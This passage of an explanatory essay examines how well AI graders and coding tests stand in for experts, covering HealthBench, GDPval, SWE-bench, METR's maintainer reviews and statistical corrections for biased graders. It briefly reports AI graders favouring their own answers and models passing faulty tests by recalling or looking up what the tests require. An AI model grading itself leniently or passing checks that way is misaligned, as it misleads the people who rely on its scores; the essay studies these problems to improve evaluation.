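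Detecting such errors requires evidence from outside pathology. Iyer and colleagues, many of whom worked for PathAI, report that the software's continuous scores correlated with noninvasive tests and predicted how long patients at F3 and F4 lived without their disease progressing. The software therefore measures something that matters to patients, rather than merely imitating pathologists' arbitrary habits. The progression result is less independent of pathology if progression at F3 included cirrhosis diagnosed by biopsy, as it often does in MASH trials.

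Software that predicts outcomes could still share pathologists' errors, since pathologists' own stages predict liver failure despite their mistakes. A stronger test would compare how well the software's scores and a panel's scores predict patients' outcomes when the two disagree about a biopsy. This would still miss mistakes that both make. To find those, researchers could look at the biopsies on which the software and the panel agree, and identify patients who do much better or worse than their stage would suggest. Some of those cases, however, would be due to chance or to the needle sampling an unrepresentative part of the liver.

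Shared errors are most serious if a drug changes how easily scar can be recognized. Different panels of pathologists might make different mistakes about such a drug, but trials that all used the same software could all repeat the same mistake.

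## AI graders checked against physicians and other professionals

PathAI's software scores the same four features of every biopsy, but language models now grade much more varied work, such as medical advice, legal memos and sales forecasts. OpenAI has published two large evaluations that use such graders, HealthBench and GDPval, and compared both graders with human experts. The HealthBench grader agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other, and the GDPval grader agreed with experts slightly less often than they agreed with each other.

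### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians practising in 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the reply. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 different criteria.

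In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), each criterion describes something an answer might contain and carries positive points if that is desirable or negative points if it is harmful. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest positive total available. The model's overall score is the average across conversations.

Suppose a user writes that her father's speech is slurred and he can't lift one arm, and asks whether he should sleep it off. This invented table shows how one answer might score.

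| Criterion | Points | Grader's verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services now | +10 | Met | 10 |
| Explains that these can be signs of a stroke | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Asks when the symptoms began | +5 | Not met | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin before a doctor has seen him | −8 | Met | −8 |

The answer earns 7 out of 20 points, or 35%. The last criterion counts as met because the answer included the sentence "an aspirin may help while you wait". The grader, GPT-4.1 in the original version, is given the conversation, the answer and one criterion, but not the points, and outputs only whether the answer meets the criterion. Two physicians might disagree about whether "may help" is a recommendation. If the grader had marked the criterion as not met, the score would have been 15 out of 20, or 75%.

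Each conversation is graded on about 11 criteria on average, so scoring one model takes more than 50,000 verdicts. Few developers could pay physicians to give that many for every new version.

### How the grader compared with physicians

To check the grader, OpenAI asked physicians to apply some of the criteria themselves. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), 186 physicians gave 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case.

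The physicians' verdict was "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time without reading anything. OpenAI therefore used a measure called macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For "met", TP is the number of cases that both the grader and the physician call met, FP is the number that only the grader calls met, and FN is the number that only the physician calls met. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The grader that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709.

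Physicians agreed with each other in 77.5% of cases. Because so many verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa was only about 0.36, close to the 0.33 that pathologists reached on inflammation in the EMMINENCE trial. OpenAI reported that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the grader and physicians. This range is below 77.5%, so it probably comes from a different measure.

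Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Adjusting for each physician's strictness would therefore remove little of the disagreement. PathAI made such an adjustment for pathologists, some of whom seem to be stricter than others. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-written conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these problems explained only about 3% of it.

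The physicians' verdicts covered only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. Most of the 48,562 criteria are specific to one conversation, and OpenAI's comparison didn't include those. The grader may do better on them, because a specific criterion states exactly which fact to look for. But physicians still disagree about specific criteria. When Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51.

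In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example. The agreement figures for GPT-4.1 on the original HealthBench don't automatically apply to these new conversations and criteria, or to any later model used as the grader. European regulators similarly qualified only one locked version of PathAI's software, though applying their rule to chatbot graders is an inference.

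### GDPval's blind comparisons

OpenAI released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in September 2025 to test models on work people do for a living. The researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public.

For the public tasks, a professional from the same occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, one by a human expert and the rest by AI models. The professional ranked the pieces and explained the ranking. Each model did each task three times, and three professionals judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

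The comparison wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A professional who recognized the style could have favoured or penalized AI work without meaning to.

Expert grading is also expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional takes 109 minutes, worth about $86, to judge a task for the first time. At that rate, nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks would cost about $170,000 per model, although later comparisons on the same task are probably quicker.

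OpenAI therefore offers an automated grader based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two pieces of work and a list of criteria that experts wrote, and picks the better piece. To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a score of 1 if it favoured the AI's work, 0 if it favoured the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's score and A the grader's, then

Agreement = 1 − |H − A|

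Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts and 70.8% between pairs of experts. A coin toss would score 50% on this measure, so the grader beat chance by 15.7 points, about three-quarters of a second expert's margin of 20.8 points.

These averages leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably. It has no internet access, can run only Python, lacks some fonts and processes sounds other than speech poorly. Three of the excluded tasks were for software developers and needed other programming languages. The averages also leave out any comparison in which the grader crashed or returned no valid score. Like the exclusion of unreliable FibroScan readings, these exclusions are reasonable, but they mean the published averages don't cover all the work a user might want graded.

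Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with them most of the time. Agreement on strong models is harder to reach and matters more to developers. OpenAI doesn't consider the automated grader a full substitute for human experts and still recommends using them for grading. It doesn't appear to have published a revised version of the grader.

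### Why equal agreement isn't enough

An AI grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other may still be unfit to replace them. One reason is that this test, as with PathAI's software, compares the grader with a single, fallible expert. If experts' errors are unrelated, a perfect grader would agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other.

The formula used earlier for three liver tests gives a rough idea of how much this matters in GDPval. Experts agree on 70.8% of comparisons and disagree on 29.2%, a margin of 0.416. If all experts are equally accurate, the square root of that margin, 0.645, equals 2b − 1, where b is an expert's accuracy, so each expert is right about 82% of the time. The grader's margin with experts is 0.314. Dividing that by 0.645 gives 0.487, so the grader is right about 74% of the time. A majority of three such experts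 would be right about 92% of the time. A five-point gap in agreement could therefore mean an 18-point gap in accuracy between the grader and a panel of three. Patwardhan and colleagues don't make this calculation, which ignores ties and assumes that every comparison has a right answer.

A more serious weakness is that agreement doesn't depend on the direction of the errors. The table below uses invented numbers to show how two physicians and an automated grader might judge 100 answers from each of two AI systems.

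| Answers | Physician 1 passes | Physician 2 passes | Grader passes | Agreement between any two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (100) | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80% |
| System B (100) | 60 | 60 | 40 | 80% |

The grader passes every system A answer that either physician passes, plus ten that both fail. For system B, it passes only 40 of the 50 answers that both physicians pass, and no others. The physicians rate the two systems equally, but the grader rates A twice as highly as B. This problem doesn't show up in kappa, which is 0.58 for every pair of raters across all 200 answers.

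The physicians' disagreements cancel out because they go both ways, but the grader's always favour A. Testing more answers would only make A's false lead look more certain, unless researchers use expert labels to correct for the bias. The same problem arose with drugs that lower liver stiffness by reducing inflammation, though the comparison is an inference. Researchers can find such a bias only by comparing the grader's average score with the experts' separately for each kind of answer.

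Published validations often report only overall agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that automated graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately.

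The rule for accepting a grader can also be too easy to meet. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared each of three senior physicians with a reference based on the other two, and a fourth physician settled disagreements. The grader would pass if its macro F1 was at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if its margin of error included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet in a small study because the margin of error is wider. In the LITMUS imaging study, by contrast, greater uncertainty made it harder for a test to pass.

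### Evidence of consistent bias

The best evidence on this problem in medicine comes from *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* by Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026). They collected 9,217 physician scores from seven studies of diagnosis and treatment decisions, then had language models grade the same answers by the same published criteria. The table shows the model that agreed best with physicians on each of three tasks.

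| Task | Grader | Agreement with physicians | Agreement between physicians | Grader's average score | Physicians' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% | 82% | 78% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% | 74% | 74% |
| Difficult cases from a medical journal | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% | 80% | 88% |

On the emergency cases, Claude agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with each other, but its average score was four points higher than theirs. On the landmark cases, Gemini's agreement with physicians was much lower, but its average score matched theirs. The level of agreement therefore didn't show whether a grader's average was biased.

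No single adjustment would fix these graders. Claude was the most lenient of the three models on the emergency cases but the harshest on the journal cases, where it averaged 71% and the physicians averaged 88%. A developer who validates a grader on one task can't assume it will be equally lenient or strict on another.

Leniency affects comparisons between models only if some models benefit more than others, which could happen if a grader favours its own answers. Even a grader that is right nearly all the time can make most of its mistakes in its own favour. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested for this bias with coding problems, where running the code shows whether a verdict is right. GPT-5 was the most accurate of 12 graders, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code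 that failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about four points out of 100. This evidence is weaker because the reference was a majority vote of five other language models, not physicians. If those models share a bias against GPT-5's style, part of the bonus could be their error.

Buckley and colleagues looked for self-preference on four of their tasks and found no systematic pattern. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the task, the grader or the way researchers measure it. GDPval's grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, but their formula uses the absolute difference between the two scores, so it can't show whether the grader was too kind or too harsh to those models.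 Averaging the grader's score minus the experts' score for each model would show this.

AI graders may also be more lenient than clinicians about overconfident answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and checked whether models noticed that information was missing. Four AI graders judged that 66% to 84% of 50 answers had handled the gap appropriately. All four were significantly more lenient than one independent clinician, who put the figure at 52%. The other independent clinician put it at 70%, within the graders' range, so the result depends heavily on which clinician is the reference. Another limitation is that the question could still be answered in 14 of the 33 shortened conversations.

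### Mistakes that no criterion mentions

A HealthBench grader could agree with physicians on every criterion and still give a dangerous answer full marks. In OpenAI's validation, physicians and the grader judged answers against the same criteria. If no criterion mentions the dose of a drug, a physician who notices a wrong dose cannot record it, and neither can the grader. This resembles the errors that a biopsy and a proxy test can share, though the comparison is an inference.

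In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens by inserting a single medical error into otherwise unchanged answers. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

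Most often, the original and altered answers received the same score. When each original was compared only with its own altered version, the AUC was 0.60 on HealthBench and close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors HealthBench missed most often, although reviewers agreed strongly that these could affect a patient's care.

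Ties were also the most common result when the researchers tried two other graders, so a better grader wouldn't solve this. A grader can catch a wrong fact only if the criteria mention it, and the people who write the criteria can't anticipate every mistake. Checking each claim against search results found many of the missed errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the original answers.

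The inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models usually make, so the study doesn't show how often HealthBench misses real ones. It does show that agreement on individual criteria is not evidence that the total score reflects an answer's safety. To test whether the score reflects safety, physicians would have to judge whole answers without the criteria.

### Whether rankings survive

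Defenders of automated grading can reply that developers mostly want to know which model is better, and that rankings may survive a good deal of bias. If a grader adds four points to every model's score, their order doesn't change. The measured gap between two models is

Measured gap = true gap + (bias towards the first − bias towards the second)

Only a difference in bias matters, and only if it is large enough to outweigh the true gap.

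Buckley and colleagues trained a small language model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, then used it to regrade the answers from five well-known studies. It reproduced the main finding of each one, including that GPT-4 did as well as or better than physicians using conventional resources. However, the grader had learned from the panels whose findings it reproduced, so the result shows that it can stand in for a particular panel but doesn't test whether that panel was right. Like a blood score fitted to biopsy results, it could have picked up the experts' systematic errors along with their knowledge. The researchers suspect that one of its generous verdicts reflects the leniency of the physicians it was trained on.

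Hisada and colleagues' results also suggest that rankings are robust, although the changes came from the criteria rather than a biased grader. They scored 18 models with criteria translated directly into Japanese, and again with criteria that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicine. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader simply repeated its work. But the two rankings put all but about 14 of the 153 pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.817).

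Pairs of closely matched models are the most likely to change places, and they are often the ones that developers care about. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists these scores on HealthBench Professional:

| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
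| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Suppose the grader scored GPT-5.4's answers four points too high, as GPT-5 did with its own answers on the original HealthBench. The standard version's true score would then be about 44, behind Claude and level with Gemini and the physicians. The ChatGPT for Clinicians version would still be well ahead of everyone else. This is only an illustration, because the four-point figure comes from GPT-5 grading a different set of conversations.

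Rankings of AI models also don't show whether those models outperform people. A grader's bias toward the way AI models write would raise every model's score but not the physicians' scores, so it wouldn't cancel out when models are compared with physicians. The same bias in GDPval would make models appear to reach human standards before they do. OpenAI avoided this risk in its main GDPval results by using human experts as graders.

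## Coding tests checked against software maintainers

In a coding benchmark, an AI agent changes a program, which is then run through a fixed set of automated tests to check whether the change works. Unlike a language model grading a medical answer, the tests don't have to interpret text, so they can't favour one model's writing style. Their results can still differ from the decisions of the maintainers who choose what goes into the software, and the evaluation group METR has measured how often this happens.

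### How SWE-bench scores a change

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, a public bug report or feature request. A developer had written a fix and tests for it, and the project had merged the fix into its software. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests.

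Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix, so they show whether the patch solves the problem. The others, a median of 51 per task, pass on both versions and show whether the patch has broken anything. A patch has to pass both kinds of test in full, and a model's score is the share of tasks where its patch does so. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

Some issues were too vague to solve, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and in 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

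Passing tests is a proxy for whether code is fit to merge. Tests cover only the behaviour their author thought to check, and they rarely show whether code is readable, documented or consistent with the rest of the project. Maintainers care about these qualities because they have to work with the code later.

### METR's 2025 comparison

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

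Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. METR found none of the four fit to merge, but a sample of four would give that result about one time in 16 even if half of the agent's test-passing patches were fit to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one didn't do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each patch, so the agent had still done much of the work.

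The reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and they didn't score any human-written patches by the same rules. The result could therefore be due to strict reviewing rather than a poor agent.

### The 2026 study and its control

METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They worked much as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the projects' automated checks and METR asked them to overlook missing tests. The main analysis counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

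On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate for patches was 34.9 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. METR's figures imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 40% of those that passed.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, chosen at random, without saying which patches were human. The projects had merged every one of these years earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rate by this figure:

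| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Accepted, relative to human patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Agents' patches | 58% | 23% | 34% |

Adjusting for the human control narrows the gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' test-passing patches, which is nearly 60% of the rate for human patches. Without the control, a reader would blame the agents for rejections that good human work also received.

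The 68% corresponds to the AUC ceiling for tests compared with biopsy, though this comparison is an inference. Both figures show how well a perfect candidate could do against a fallible reference. Mehta and colleagues had to assume biopsy's error rates, but METR could measure its reviewers' strictness because it had work that the projects had already accepted.

Because there were only 47 patches, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such work could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 15 and 30 points. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

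Dividing by 68% also assumes that every human patch deserved to be merged. The patches are in the benchmark only because someone once approved them, and some of those approvals may have been too generous. Patients entered the EMMINENCE trial through a similar selection, and their biopsies looked better on a second reading. If some human patches were flawed, the adjustment raises the agents' scores too much. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives a reason to doubt merging as a standard. It examined agents' fixes for slow software and found that most of the tests merged with them also passed on the unfixed code, so those tests couldn't show that the fixes worked.

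The control doesn't measure how often maintainers accept bad work, either. If they approved 10% of unfit patches, the share of test-passing patches that were really fit to merge would fall from nearly 60% to about 50%.

METR also couldn't rule out that the maintainers knew whether a human or an agent had written each patch. They might have recognized a human patch from their own project, or an agent's style. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers reject contributions on principle or simply because they look AI-generated. Any such bias among METR's reviewers would exaggerate the gap.

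### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches didn't properly solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many failures of the first two kinds, but most tests don't check how code is written.

The mix of reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

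Judgments of quality depend partly on taste. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so METR couldn't measure how often two would disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches. All five agreed on 118 (62%), about what one would expect if each developer departed from the consensus 9% of the time. Those developers were judging whether a patch was correct, and people probably disagree more about style.

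METR tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of human patches met this standard. The unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers fell to 23.8 points, or about 18 after dividing by the human rate. Taste in the finishing touches therefore seems to explain some of the gap, but not most.

A more basic objection is that the agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The human patches in the control were the finished versions, so the study compared the agents' first drafts with finished human work. METR accepts this and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code.

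Merge records from real projects include revision, but they are harder to interpret. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes submitted by five coding agents. Projects merged many of them but left a substantial fraction unmerged, sometimes because tests failed or the fix was incomplete, and sometimes because of timing or the project's workflow.

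### Newer models

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it. METR doesn't appear to have repeated the review with them. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require of a patch for each of 150 tasks. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks.

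These scores differ from acceptance rates because they give extra credit for good style. Tests and language models apply the maintainers' criteria, so FrontierCode is itself a proxy. The announcement doesn't report how often maintainers reviewing the patches afresh agreed with the grades. It also claims an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, but describes this in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer errors of both kinds.

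One of its examples shows how demanding the criteria can be. Opus 4.8's code displayed a multi-line warning exactly as the maintainer wanted, but failed because it might misbehave if someone later changed another function. A maintainer could reasonably object to that, though no user would notice the difference today. Cognition has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

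### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject work that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which was not mentioned in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

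The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark. Wu and colleagues point out that a sample chosen for its failures can't show how common faults are overall. An audit of failures can also reveal tests that reject good work, but it will mostly miss tests that accept bad work. The audit resembles the FibroTest group's review of disagreements with biopsy, though this comparison is an inference.

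Other researchers have looked for bad patches among those that passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, and Wu and colleagues report that these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or 20%. But its developers first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 tasks because they depended on details of the human fix and could unfairly reject correct patches.

Experts can't always tell whether a patch is correct. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), researchers looked for inputs on which an agent's patch that had passed the tests behaved differently from the human fix. They inspected 77 patches with suspicious differences and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because nobody had written down what the program should do.

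Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models look for tests that require details the task doesn't specify. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. One of the models then loosened the tests for the flagged Verified tasks. When the researchers reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, all from the 30 best entries on the benchmark's leaderboard, 61% passed.

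Loosening any test will let more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed the loosened versions. Counting every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each entry's total and change the rank of 28 of the 30 entries. These gains are upper limits, since some of the patches may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks.

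This seems to conflict with METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR had checked failed patches for 27 issues and found an acceptable patch for only one. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, about a third of an average entry's failures would pass if the tests were loosened. But METR's maintainers accepted only about 40% of patches that passed the original tests. If they were equally strict with patches that passed only the loosened tests, they would accept about 14% of all failures, and 27 issues are too few to rule that out. At that rate, METR's adjusted gap would be roughly 15 points instead of 24.

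### Trend and usefulness

Across METR's five models, maintainers' acceptance broadly rose with test scores, so the higher scores reflected better code. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence that the gap between them is widening. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were the best available at release. The gap narrowed in scikit-learn.

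Pass rates become a poor guide to progress near the top of the scale. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, a gain of 30 tasks, far fewer than the 82 with known faults. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the human fixes from memory. A model that remembers a function's name can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail.

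OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model scoring 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests were too lax or because it guessed, remembered or looked up what the tests required. Much of the 57-point rise is probably real, but small differences between the leading models mean little.

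A pass rate overstates how often people could merge an agent's first draft unchanged. METR found this in all three projects it studied, with adjusted gaps from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Nobody has shown how large the gap is for current models.

An acceptance rate isn't a complete measure of usefulness either. A rejected patch that needs 26 minutes of work may still save a developer an hour, while an acceptable one may take a long time to review. Measuring the time saved would be more direct, but that has become difficult. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 20% in early 2025, and it began a new experiment that August. METR (2026) considers the new results unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI.

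## Correcting an AI grader with a small set of expert labels

Experts can't review every answer, and an automated grader can be biased, so statisticians have developed ways to combine many automated grades with a few expert labels. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines instead treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as pooling verdicts from several differently worded prompts.

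### The Rogan-Gladen correction

One method comes from disease surveys. A screening test gives some false positives and misses some cases, so the share of people who test positive usually differs from the share who are ill. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating the share who are ill from the share who test positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to AI graders, estimating the share of answers that are right from the share the grader marks right.

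The grader passes a right answer with a probability equal to its sensitivity, and a wrong one with a probability of 1 minus its specificity:

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 60% of a model's answers, the share that are actually right is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or 46%. Out of 1,000 answers, 462 would be right. The grader would pass 439 of those and 161 of the 538 wrong answers, for a total of 600, or 60%.

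This grader scores weak models too high, because they give many wrong answers and it marks some of those as correct. It scores models too low if they are right more than 86% of the time. It also shrinks the differences between models. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for two models, a true gap of 10 points between them will show up as 6.5 points.

Developers don't know a grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. They have to estimate them from answers that experts have labelled, which makes the corrected rate less certain. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

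Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²C(1 − C)/m₀ + θ²S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S + C − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n graded answers, θ is the corrected rate, and S and C are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones. The table shows the results for the example, with 1,000 graded answers and expert labels for 100 right and 100 wrong ones.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
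|---|---|---|
| Treat the grader as correct | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Correct it, knowing S and C exactly | 46% | ±4.7 points |
| Correct it, estimating S and C from 200 labels | 46% | ±9.3 points |

The first estimate has the smallest margin but is wrong by 14 points. Running the grader on a million answers would reduce the last margin only to ±8.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

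Lee and colleagues tested the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous chatbots. Raw grades from GPT-4.1-mini gave biased win rates for all six chatbots they studied. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

A developer could also ignore the grader and use expert labels alone. If experts labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and found 46% of them right, the margin of error would be ±6.9 points, smaller than the corrected grader's ±9.3. Lee and colleagues show that when a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the correction can do better than the same number of expert labels alone. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

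Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found much the same when they had eight models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. The correction saved labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of grader and model on one benchmark, and for none on a second benchmark that included images. Even this result favors the graders, because the calculation assumes that experts can label the ideal mix of right and wrong answers without first finding out which are which.

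These poor results are partly due to the Rogan-Gladen formula. When experts label a random sample of a model's answers, the labels provide a direct estimate of how often the model is right. The formula doesn't use this estimate, because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that avoids this waste. For averages, it is the same as an older technique from survey sampling called the difference estimator:

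Estimate = grader's average over all answers + average of (expert's score − grader's score) on the labelled answers

If N answers have only a grade and n others have both a grade and an expert label, then

Variance = Var(grader's score) / N + Var(expert's score − grader's score) / n

N is usually so large that the first term hardly matters. The second depends on how much the differences vary, not on their average size, so a grader that always gave exactly ten points too many would not increase it.

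Suppose the grader passes 58% of 10,000 answers, and experts also label 200 randomly chosen ones:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 88 | 32 | 120 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 92 | 108 | 200 |

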